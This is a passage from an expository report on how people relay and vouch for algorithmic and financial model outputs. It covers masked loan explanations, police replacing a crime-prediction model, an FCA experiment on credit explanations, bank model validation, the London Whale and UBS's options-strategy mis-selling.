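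Unlike the bank's customers, the supply chain managers asked follow-up questions. One called a sorter to ask why the machine had rejected so many seeds from a batch. The sorter hesitated, glanced at the graph and said it was probably discoloration. Later that week, the manager complained in a team meeting that "color" was not enough information to plan where to send the seed.

The sorters also worked with the machines every day, and gradually noticed patterns in the images that might show how the seeds would grow. They began adding this new knowledge to the AI's output, a practice that Mayer and colleagues call enhancing. When a batch had an ambiguous quality score, a sorter would open the images and explain to the manager that, for example, uneven chlorophyll levels can mean uneven germination. They would then discuss which markets and climates might suit the seed. These conversations grew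 into weekly meetings, and the sorters began small research projects to compare image features with results in the field.

Such a project can show whether a feature predicts how seeds grow, but not whether the model rejected a batch because of that feature. A manager choosing a market for the seed may reasonably care more about how it will grow than how the model works.

When buyers complained, managers called a sorter for proof that the seed was good. They sometimes refused a refund, arguing that the buyer had not taken proper care of the seed. The explanation had passed from the sorter to the manager to the buyer, who was furthest from the machine and lost money because of it.

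### Recruiters, showcasing and calibrating

The recruiters started in a weaker position. Senior managers often dismissed their choices, believing that their own business experience gave them a better idea of who would succeed. This mattered because the recruiters' appraisals partly depended on how many of their candidates passed the interviews. In 2018, the firm introduced an AI tool that selected candidates using statistical links between personality traits and employees' performance. The recruiters welcomed it because it gave them apparently objective facts to present.

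The recruiters turned to showcasing, which means displaying the AI's output and keeping one's own judgment out of the explanation. One recruiter introduced a candidate by praising her "super good AI score" and pointing to a word cloud as evidence that she was "assertive but modest as well". But the recruiters did not understand these outputs well, and one told the researchers, "I have no clue why these traits were chosen".

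Showcasing lets clients see what the system produced, so it seems more honest than masking, but a number is of little use to clients who don't know how to read it. One senior manager asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. When the recruiter said it was low, the manager asked why, since there was nothing to compare it with.

As such complaints increased, the recruiters spent four months working with the AI's developers on a new candidate report. Mayer and colleagues call this calibrating, which means adjusting the output itself to make it clearer and more convincing. The recruiters wrote a description for each score and chose the high- and low-performing employees with whom the report would compare candidates. They also had the report include interview questions about each candidate's weaker traits.

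Senior managers liked the new reports and began to rely on the AI's output when they were undecided. One manager doubted a candidate's motivation but was impressed by her intelligence. He argued for hiring her partly because her AI score of more than 1,000 was the highest of all the candidates.

Unlike masking, which hides the AI's involvement, calibrating makes people's decisions look like the AI's. The recruiters had decided what counted as a good comparison, but the report looked like the work of the software alone. With a different comparison group, the same trait might have looked like a strength instead of a weakness. A manager who didn't know the recruiters had chosen the group would have had no reason to question it.

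### Accepted explanations and faithful ones

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences between the workplaces to whether clients valued the experts' knowledge and whether repeated contact gave the experts feedback.

| Experts | Did clients value their knowledge? | Did they get regular feedback? | First practice | Later practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | Yes | No | Masking | Masking |
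| Seed sorters | Yes | Yes | Masking | Enhancing |
| Recruiters | Often not | Yes | Showcasing | Calibrating |

Experts with a valued skill saw the AI as a threat to that skill and hid its output, while the recruiters saw the AI as support and displayed its output. Only those who regularly heard from their clients changed what they did.

This account is plausible, but three workplaces are not many for separating the effects of two conditions, and no workplace had clients who both doubted the experts and seldom met them. The bank's customers were also members of the public, whereas a supply chain manager could raise a complaint in a team meeting. That difference may explain the customers' silence as much as their infrequent visits do.

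The researchers studied whether clients understood and accepted the explanations, but did not compare them with what the models had computed. Managers used the later explanations from the sorters and recruiters, which is evidence that those explanations were plausible. They may also have been faithful, but the study can't show this. There is better evidence that some of the masked explanations were unfaithful, because the people who gave them admitted that they weren't the model's reasons.

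Mayer and colleagues advise experts to learn what clients need and tailor their explanations accordingly. Tailoring would probably make explanations more useful and easier to accept, but it could also make false ones more convincing unless someone checks them against the model. The consultants' customers rarely complained even when they were confused, so complaints are not a reliable check.

### Police officers who replaced the predictions

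The loan consultants could change the reasons for a decision but not the decision itself. A group of intelligence officers in the Dutch police had more freedom, and eventually replaced an algorithm's predictions with their own judgment. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is based on 31 months of fieldwork with them. An earlier version of the study, in Waardenburg's dissertation *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), describes step by step how the officers came to replace the predictions.

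Police data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, to predict where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were likely. Each week it produced a map that showed high-risk squares in color. The intelligence officers, who had previously searched databases for other police staff, had to turn the map into something local police managers could use. The data scientists believed the officers could do this without understanding how the model worked.

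At first, the officers acted as messengers. They copied the predictions into a list, which meant choosing a timeframe from a menu 168 times. Police managers showed little enthusiasm for the list, which was too long and included no causes.

The officers then became interpreters. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square had turned red, and one said that even the top three variables would help. The data scientists answered that the algorithm could not easily show this and that its mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning. They gave the officers a list of all the variables that did not show which ones had mattered for a particular prediction.

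This answer is surprising because the model Waardenburg describes was a logistic regression with 47 predictive variables, such as the time since the last burglary and the average house price. A logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results, so software could have listed the variables that contributed most to a square's score. The list would not have revealed the causes of crime, and related variables can make the weights hard to interpret, but it would have answered much of the officers' question. The officers found the model opaque at least partly because nobody built the tool they had asked for.

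Instead, the officers searched police records for likely reasons. They cut the list from an average of 28 timeframes to five and from 56 locations to two, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them. They also added details such as outdated locks or possible suspects, without knowing whether these were related to the prediction. The managers were pleased and set aside about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings for the officers' advice.

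In their last role, as curators, the officers based their recommendations on their own analysis of police data. "We don't refer to CAS anymore", said one, who added that the managers always followed the officers' recommendations. Yet a police manager still praised CAS for giving direction to police work, crediting the model for what had become largely human advice. At the bank, by contrast, customers received the model's decisions with human reasons attached.

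The officers' advice may well have been better than the algorithm's. They used more sources of data, and they had reported that it was predicting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed, although a data scientist insisted that cars could park there. But their substitutions made the system hard to judge. While the officers were still interpreting its predictions, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg points out that the decline may have had other causes. Even if the advice helped, the officers had already removed most of the algorithm's predictions and added information of their own.

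### Clients looking for errors

Clients come last in the chain, but they know the facts of their own case and may notice an error everyone else has missed. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment with 8,860 UK adults that tested which explanations help clients notice such errors.

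Each participant saw five imaginary credit decisions, each with the applicant's details, the outcome and an explanation. Participants had to imagine being the applicant and either accept or challenge each decision. They knew the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers.

Two of the decisions, one approval and one rejection, were correct. The other three were wrongful rejections:

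- **Wrong data:** the algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- **Too much weight on one factor:** the algorithm considered only debt collection accounts, and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of available credit.
- **Relevant facts ignored:** the algorithm did not take into account important information, including an income of £280,000.

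The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from, and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used the data. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm considered, how important each one was, and whether it made approval more or less likely. A third group saw both explanations, and a fourth saw both plus the exact decision rule.

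The table shows the comparison group's results as percentages. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower each group scored.

| Result | Data list | Factors | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
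| Challenged the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

More than 90% of every group recognized the two correct decisions. Information about how the algorithm worked helped a little when the data were wrong, but did much more harm when the algorithm's logic was at fault. The people who received this information were still more confident in their ability to challenge a wrong decision. They were also 16 to 18 percentage points better at identifying the most important factor, but the information didn't help them see that the algorithm was giving that factor too much weight.

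Belton and colleagues suspect that when people see how an algorithm reaches a decision, they check whether it followed its own logic instead of asking whether the logic is sound. The decision rule made that logic explicit, and adding it to the combined explanation reduced the share who challenged each of the three wrong decisions. The slight improvement with wrong data may simply have occurred because participants had fewer items to look through. The researchers did not design the experiment to test either idea.

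The explanations in this experiment were faithful, because the algorithm was a simple decision tree and the screen showed the rule it had applied. A client can therefore get a true explanation of a decision, understand it reasonably well, and still be less likely to object when the decision is wrong.

Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show that explaining a decision is worse than giving no explanation. The researchers also counted a decision as wrong if it did not match their prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. In the two cases of faulty logic, participants had no direct way to check that prediction, and some real lenders might have rejected the same applicants. Asking participants for their opinion would not have revealed the problem, since more than 90% of every group found the information helpful.

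The case with the wrong data is less debatable and matters most for masking. More than nine in ten participants in every group challenged the decision, which they could do by comparing the data behind it with the applicant's details. A bank customer can't make this comparison if the consultant hides the screen and invents a reason. Seeing the screen would not be enough either if it showed only "unstable financial situation", because the customer would also need the data behind those words.

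## What does bank model validation show about independent checking?

A rejected applicant can check whether the data on a screen about them is correct, but cannot rerun the model that rejected them. Banks employ model validators who can. Validators are people other than the model's developers who check that it works as intended and that its limits are known. Of all the intermediaries between developer and client, they have the best chance of catching a false explanation, because they usually have access to the test records and often to the model itself.

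### What a validator does

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out how US supervisors now view model validation. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

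The validator judges the design's conceptual soundness by asking why the developers chose these inputs, what they assumed, and whether their data suit the purpose. Balance volatility might predict default because people in financial trouble tend to run their accounts down. But it might also flag freelancers, whose income is irregular but who may repay as reliably as anyone else. The validator would check whether the developers' tests address this, and ask for more tests if they don't.

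Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicted that 4% of 1,000 approved borrowers with short account histories would default, which would be 40 people, and 62 did. If the prediction was right and the borrowers defaulted independently of each other, the standard deviation would be

√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 6.2.

The actual number is about 3.5 standard deviations too high, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A recession might explain it better, because it makes many borrowers default together. The validator would therefore check whether borrowers with long histories also did worse than predicted.

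In lending, validators can't use this method directly on rejected applications, because the bank can't observe whether those applicants would have repaid. Validators can look for indirect evidence, such as how rejected applicants later handled loans from other lenders. But the bank still has the least outcome data on rejections, which are the decisions it has to explain.

Ongoing monitoring is necessary because a model can start to fail after it is approved. If the bank begins advertising to students, for example, a much larger share of applicants will have short credit histories than in the data the developers used. Someone has to track the figures that would reveal such a problem and decide in advance how bad they may get before the bank adjusts or rebuilds the model.

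The validator also records the model's limits, such as not having been tested on business loans. The agencies acknowledge that serious risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and that people who use a model's output benefit from understanding and communicating its limitations. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the agencies consider it sound practice to tell the people concerned about the limitations and choose suitable controls, such as restricting the model's use.

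A bank can validate its loan model without checking any of the explanations given for its scores. The tool that produces the attributions is separate from the model, and someone has to decide to validate it too. Outcomes analysis helps little with this, because a borrower's later behavior may show that a score was too low but not that balance volatility was the reason.

### Effective challenge

A validator who finds a problem still has to get somebody to fix it. The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need the skill to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get it changed.

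Each of these qualities is of little use without the others. A junior statistician in a separate department may see that the loan model misjudges short histories but be unable to delay its launch. A senior executive could delay it but might not know what to ask. The head of the development team has both the knowledge and the authority, but may have promised the sales department that the model would be ready by March. The meteorologists in Lahsen's study had relevant experience and some distance from the modelers, but felt they had little influence.

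Independence also requires separate evidence, which a separate reporting line does not guarantee. Suppose the developers' tests and the validator's tests each miss one fault in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only one fault in 25 gets past both. If the validator just reads the developers' results, nearly one in five still gets through. Most reviews probably fall in between, because the two teams often use the same data and learned the same methods.

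### What changed in the 2026 guidance

The new guidance, SR 26-2, appeared on April 17, 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how large US banks validated models since the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
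| Banks concerned | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Checking the design | Review of the theory, documentation and developers' evidence | Much the same, but interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for some models |
| Who validates | Generally people with no role in developing or using the model | Rigor matters more than organizational structure |
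| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Departing from the guidance | No explicit assurance | Does not in itself lead to supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The 2011 wording on incentives was stronger in one way, because it included them in the definition of effective challenge. The new guidance mentions misaligned incentives between development and validation groups only as a matter of governance. Incentives matter because a validator in a separate department is formally independent but may have little reason to look for problems if managers reward the department for approving models quickly.

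The change to design checks is realistic. A model made of thousands of small decision trees has no theory comparable to an economist's equation for a validator to review. Interpretability measures, such as feature attributions, may at least show that the model relies heavily on an input that makes no sense, but they can be unfaithful to the model. In the loan example, a validator who judged the model using the bank's explanation tool would be relying on an imitation that matches the model in only 70% of cases with short histories.

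Benchmarking, which compares the model with another one, avoids that problem but gives no reasons. Two models trained on the same lending records may also agree because they make the same mistakes. A validator who uses either method should report how well the method itself performed.

The assurance about supervisory criticism follows rules that the agencies adopted in 2021 and that the new guidance cites. Those rules already stopped examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance. Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. KPMG (2026) reads the text the same way in a note for clients.

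Still, the explicit assurance may weaken validators inside a bank. A validator can delay a profitable model more easily if colleagues expect an examiner to ask about it. CBA (2025), a trade association for consumer banks, had complained to the White House about the old arrangement, saying that supervisors interpreted the guidance inconsistently and that the resulting uncertainty made it harder to adopt AI. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee made the opposite complaint and wanted regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

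### The gap for generative and agentic AI

The agencies' guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies still expect banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for both. Other kinds of AI remain within the guidance.

The guidance clearly covers the invented loan model. It probably also covers the explanation tool, since the tool uses statistical methods to turn data into numerical estimates. It does not cover a chatbot that turns those estimates into a letter to the applicant, even though the chatbot could easily drop the caveat about short histories or add a reason that nobody calculated.

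When it announced the guidance, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on this in the near future. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post from an open-source finance foundation, therefore treated the exclusion as an invitation to shape the rules rather than a retreat. By early December, nearly eight months after the announcement, the request had apparently not appeared. Neither the OCC's *2026 news releases* (2026), which run to December 4, nor its *2026 bulletins* (2026), which run to December 2, include one.

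On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a bulletin introducing a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's current name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to what would happen if a system failed, how far it can act on its own and how closely people oversee it than to how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

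The framework covers testing, documentation and independent challenge, but only partly fills the gap. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Banks may find some principles of model risk management useful, and may adapt how often they check a system and how independent those checks are.

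The OCC also disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human had "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. In this small example of vouching, readers learn that a person took responsibility for the text, but not who that person was or what they checked.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

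### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a validation group when it approved one of the best-known faulty models in banking, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. In 2012 the bank lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. One London trader's positions were so large that he became known as the London Whale.

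A bank summary among the exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) shows that the positions grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

The bank limited such positions partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. JPMorgan set that share at 5%. In January 2012, the CIO's growing positions helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit. The CIO could have reduced them, but it was also expecting a new VaR model that would produce lower risk estimates.

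Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the CIO, had built the new model. In its final report in January 2013, JPMorgan's management task force found that he had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he received. Emails among the Senate exhibits show that his colleagues were eager to have the model. One hoped that "we get this approved as we speak", and another advised keeping "the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". A third estimated the CIO's VaR at about $76 million under the new method, compared with more than $115 million under the old one, and predicted that the problems with limits would end the following Monday.

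The task force also found that the reviewers had noticed staff calculating VaR by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets, a process the reviewers called "error prone". They asked the CIO to automate it but approved the model before that happened, without good reason to think it could be done in time, and nobody followed up. The reviewers also accepted limited back-testing (comparing the model's past estimates with actual gains and losses) and relied heavily on test results that the CIO had supplied.

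One of the spreadsheets miscalculated how much a rate had changed. It divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. If a rate rose from 100 to 102, the spreadsheet would have calculated 2 ÷ 202, or 0.99%, instead of 2 ÷ 101, or 1.98%.

When the new model took effect in late January, the CIO's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The task force thought the spreadsheet error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, but could not say by how much. The error may not explain the whole drop, even though VaR also fell by half, because the new method differed in other ways and the CIO had expected it to produce lower figures.

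A longer back-test would probably have exposed an error of this size. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and a model reports half the correct VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%. Over 250 trading days, that means about 51 such losses instead of 12 or 13, which a reviewer could hardly miss. Over 20 days, it means an average of four instead of one, with a nearly one-in-five chance of two or fewer, so a reviewer could easily have thought the model was fine.

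The reviewers had enough expertise to recognize that the process was error-prone, but they approved the model before the CIO had fixed that process, and after that their condition had no effect. The bank could report a VaR from an approved model, while the doubts stayed in the review file. This is uncertainty absorption through formal approval. The reviewers had grounds to vouch for parts of the method, but their approval allowed others to treat the whole calculation as fit for use.

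Better validation might not have prevented the loss, because managers had other warnings. According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate inquiry, another of the bank's models indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, and a CIO risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". When positions exceeded other risk limits, the head of the CIO agreed to raise them. The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, later called the way the bank had put the VaR model into use "shocking", but had not stopped it at the time.

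A separate group in the CIO was supposed to check the values that traders assigned to their positions. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that traders had overvalued the portfolio to hide losses. Senior managers had learned from the bank's own reviews that the checking group was ["woefully ineffective"](SEC) and too close to the traders.

Information also failed to reach the top of the bank. In a consent order quoted in Financial Planning's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $920 Million for London Whale Loss*, the Federal Reserve faulted the bank for lacking controls to ensure full disclosure to senior management and the board. JPMorgan's interim account, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), had already described the CIO's judgment, execution and escalation as poor. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old VaR model, which raised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million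 to $129 million.

### Models from vendors

JPMorgan's reviewers could have opened the spreadsheets, but a validator whose bank bought its model from a vendor may see neither the code nor the data. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that vendors may withhold these because they are proprietary. They still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, but they don't explain how it can understand the data without access to it.

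A validator can still learn a lot by running the model, even without access to its code. They can enter data on the bank's past applicants, compare the predictions with what those borrowers did, and compare the results with those of a simpler model built in-house. They can also change one input at a time, much as Bracke and colleagues did with their mortgage model.

Other faults are harder to find from outside. The vendor may have developed the model on some of the cases the bank uses to test it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The vendor may also update the model after the validation, so the validator's signature applies to a version the bank no longer uses. If the contract doesn't allow the bank to run its own tests, the validator has only the vendor's report and passes on the vendor's claims without checking them.

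In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 34% of firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, and 46% reported only a partial one. Third parties supplied a third of the AI applications, up from 17% in 2022. Firms rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests that some of the 34% may have overestimated theirs.

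A 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues for the Financial Stability Institute also considers models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of risk, or set an output floor, which is a minimum for the model's result. A floor limits how low the result can go even if nobody can explain the model. If JPMorgan had required the new VaR to stay at or above 80% of the old one until a year of back-testing was complete, the reported figure would have fallen only to about $106 million.

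Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable, and that supervisors need staff with the skills to judge them. If a vendor supplies attributions with its model, the validator therefore needs to check those as well as the model.

US agencies are also reconsidering their broader advice on suppliers. They proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September 2026 and extended the comment period in November, according to the OCC's list of bulletins.

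### Does validation reduce errors?

Banks can readily show that validation took place because they keep inventories of their models, dates of reviews and lists of findings that developers have resolved. But a bank could have complete records and still have poor models. JPMorgan's review file, for example, contained an accurate warning about the spreadsheets and a plan for fixing them.

It is much harder to show that validation makes models more accurate. A simple comparison of validated and unvalidated models would be misleading, because banks validate their most important and complex models most thoroughly. There seems to be no published experiment in which banks randomly assigned models to strict or light validation and compared the errors.

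Research on banks' risk models gives some grounds for doubt. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its own value-at-risk estimates more often in the following quarter. Imprecise modeling alone doesn't obviously explain why the errors increased when the bank had most to gain from reporting less risk.

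Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a similar pattern in German lending. Banks that used their own models to calculate capital requirements systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported it more. Supervisors had to approve these models before banks could use them this way. Neither study measured the quality of validation, and the models might have been even worse without it. But the findings show that approval did not prevent errors in the banks' favor.

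The best evidence that a second check finds real faults comes from the European Central Bank, which carried out 200 investigations of internal models at 65 large banks between 2016 and 2021. Supervisors had already approved these models, and the banks had to validate them themselves, but the reviewers still found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The resulting measures raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need, by about €275 billion, or 12%.

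The European reviewers had all the elements of effective challenge. They were specialists, they did not work for the banks, and they could compel changes. However, the number of shortcomings they found does not show how many they missed, and a higher capital requirement does not prove that a model's predictions have improved. A bank could test its own validators more directly by planting known faults in a model and counting how many they find.

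## What does the mis-selling of complex financial products show?

Validators can run the model they are checking, but people who sell a complex financial product usually depend on what colleagues tell them about it. Their employers also expect them to persuade clients as well as inform them. Mis-selling means describing a product misleadingly to sell it, or selling it to someone it does not suit. When a complex product fails, regulators can demand the emails, slides and risk reports behind it. These documents often show what each intermediary knew, which researchers observing AI at work can rarely establish.

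### The UBS options strategy

Between February 2016 and February 2017, about 600 clients of UBS Financial Services, a US subsidiary of the Swiss bank, put about $2 billion into its Yield Enhancement Strategy, or YES. The main record of these sales is the SEC's *In the Matter of UBS Financial Services Inc* (2022), a settlement order that contains the regulator's findings.

The strategy used options, which in this case were contracts whose value depended on the S&P 500 index of US shares. A put pays its owner if the index ends below an agreed level, and a call pays if it ends above one. The YES managers sold puts and calls that would pay out only if the index moved a long way, and kept what buyers paid for them. They also bought puts and calls with levels still further away, which limited the possible loss. Clients kept their shares and bonds but pledged them as collateral.

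An invented trade shows how this works. Suppose the index stands at 2,000. The managers sell a put at 1,900 and a call at 2,100, buy a put at 1,800 and a call at 2,200, and collect 10 points overall. If S is the level of the index when the options expire, the profit in points is

10 − max(1,900 − S, 0) + max(1,800 − S, 0) − max(S − 2,100, 0) + max(S − 2,200, 0),

where max(a, 0) means a if a is positive and zero otherwise.

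| Index at expiry | Change in the index | Profit in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | −15% | −90 |
| 1,850 | −7.5% | −40 |
| 1,900 to 2,100 | 5% or less either way | +10 |
| 2,150 | +7.5% | −40 |
| 2,300 | +15% | −90 |

The trade makes a small profit in a calm market, and one full loss cancels nine full gains. If each month independently had a 1-in-20 chance of a full loss, the managers would still have a 54% chance of getting through a year without one. A good track record is therefore weak evidence of what a bad month would cost.

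### What people at each link knew

UBS had recruited the YES managers from Credit Suisse in late 2015, with upfront awards of about $50 million. UBS calculated daily how much each client's account could lose. During the year of sales, the potential maximum loss was generally between 10% and 20%. A chart from September 2016 showed a loss of about 18% if the market fell by about 12%. UBS did not share these reports with its advisers or their clients.

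The advisers learned about YES from presentations, phone calls, a mass email and a 17-page slide deck. In the email, the managers highlighted that the strategy's "worst year was down 1.02%". They generally told advisers and clients that it had gained about 3% to 5% a year. They acknowledged that it had lost as much as 11% in a single month, but said the loss created an opportunity to sell new options at higher prices. They sometimes compared the strategy to selling hurricane insurance.

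Both loss figures can be true. If they describe the same accounts, the strategy must have gained at least 11% in the other eleven months of the year that contained the bad month, more than twice its usual gain for a whole year. The reassuring annual figure therefore depended on a quick recovery, which nobody could promise the next client. Unlike in ordinary uncertainty absorption, the managers did pass on the worrying number, but told advisers to see it as good news.

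Clients received standard warnings that large market moves could cause losses and that selling options was risky. They chose how much collateral to put at risk and signed documents acknowledging that they could lose money, which is true of almost any investment. Apart from the standard warnings, UBS did not explain or quantify the downside risk in anything it gave them.

YES began to lose money in early 2018. In December, the S&P 500 fell 15% in just over three weeks and ended the month down 11%. The strategy lost 13% that month and 18% over the year. UBS's internal reports had put the potential loss in this range, but many advisers were as surprised as their clients.

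The SEC (2022) announced that UBS would pay about $25 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, so the account of who knew what is the SEC's and was not tested in court. The SEC didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive clients, because negligence was enough for the violations it found. UBS had to return the $17.4 million penalty to clients through a special fund. According to NYU's *In the Matter of UBS Financial Services Inc*, an entry in its database of enforcement cases, the SEC closed the fund in April 2026.

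### Knowledge the bank already had

UBS also hired ordinary advisers from Credit Suisse, who together with the YES managers brought about 300 client accounts with about $1 billion in the strategy. These advisers and clients, a rough comparison group for the newer clients, generally understood that YES could lose a lot, and most or all of them stayed with it because of its record. So it was clearly possible to explain the risk, and people who understood it did not necessarily leave. But the SEC found that some of the newer clients would not have invested if they had known the risk that was withheld from them.

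The comparison is limited because the Credit Suisse group had more experience with the strategy, and because the SEC did not publish how many of the other advisers misunderstood it or how it judged their understanding.

UBS had also identified the remedy before it sold YES to new clients. In November 2015, an internal email listed adviser training among the conditions that followed the strategy's approval. A July 2016 document required advisers to attest that they had completed the training before opening an account for a client, and a December 2016 manual repeated the requirement. The SEC nevertheless found the training inadequate throughout the year of sales. As with JPMorgan's risk model, staff had correctly identified the problem, but the bank went ahead without solving it.

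The managers who supervised the advisers did not fully understand YES either. According to an internal document from February 2017, compliance staff had warned about this and said it could lead to poor supervision. UBS hired a specialist supervisor, who asked for better training and a test of whether advisers understood the strategy. In March, UBS stopped accepting new investments while it reviewed the program.

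The compliance staff were right and put their concern in writing, but by then UBS had been selling the strategy for a year. Risk staff, the YES managers and the former Credit Suisse advisers all knew enough to warn the others, so the case doesn't support the idea that intermediaries fail because nobody in the organization understands the product.

### Sincere advisers with bad advice

The SEC's findings don't show why individual advisers recommended YES. Some accepted the comparison with hurricane insurance, so they may have believed in the strategy. But clients paid an average fee of 1.5% a year, half of which went to the YES managers and the advisers who referred clients to them, so money may also have been a reason.

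Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, separated these motives by looking at how advisers invested their own money. They used records from two Canadian firms whose advisers earned commissions on the mutual funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients' interests first. Their 2018 draft covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013.

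If commissions were the whole story, advisers would have sold expensive funds to clients and bought cheap ones for themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues found the opposite:

| Measure | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual cost of the funds they bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of investments in low-cost passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Rank of the funds they bought by past-year return (100 is the best) | 60 | 63 |

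Both groups earned about 3% a year less than comparable passive investments after fees. Advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year if they had copied their clients' portfolios.

To check whether clients had chosen advisers who already shared their tastes, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Before these clients switched advisers, about 1% of their purchases coincided with a purchase by their future adviser. After the switch, that share more than quadrupled. This is good evidence that advisers influenced what their clients bought.

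It also seems unlikely that advisers bought expensive funds only to persuade clients to do the same. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser showed it to them. More than 400 advisers stopped advising clients during the period, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. Although they no longer had clients to persuade, they continued to choose actively managed funds with high past returns, and these funds were just as expensive for their type as before.

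Linnainmaa and colleagues do not rule out conflicts of interest. Some advisers may have put commissions first, and advisers in other firms or countries may behave differently. One of the researchers received funding for the work from Canadian financial firms. A firm could also profit from sincere advisers by hiring people who already believe in expensive products. The researchers think this did not happen at the two firms, because the advisers there were independent franchisees and the firms did little more than check their licenses. At other firms, though, a conflict of interest could shape the advice without the advisers knowing.

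Buyers often feel reassured when a seller owns the product. In the Canadian data, ownership was good evidence that the adviser meant well, but it didn't indicate that the advice was good.

### Agents who followed the commission

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) found much clearer signs of self-interest among life insurance agents in India. They trained people to visit agents as customers and ask for a recommendation. The visitors did not know what the study was testing.

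The experiment relied on a choice with a fairly clear right answer. Term insurance pays only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life and endowment policies combine insurance with savings. In one example, a 35-year-old man wants 500,000 rupees of cover. An endowment policy would cost him 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, and a term policy would cost 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. Buying the term policy and putting the difference into government savings certificates paying 8% would leave his family with more money whichever year he died. If he lived, his savings after 25 years would be worth 50% more than the endowment policy. Economists call the endowment policy "dominated" because the alternative is better whether he lives or dies.

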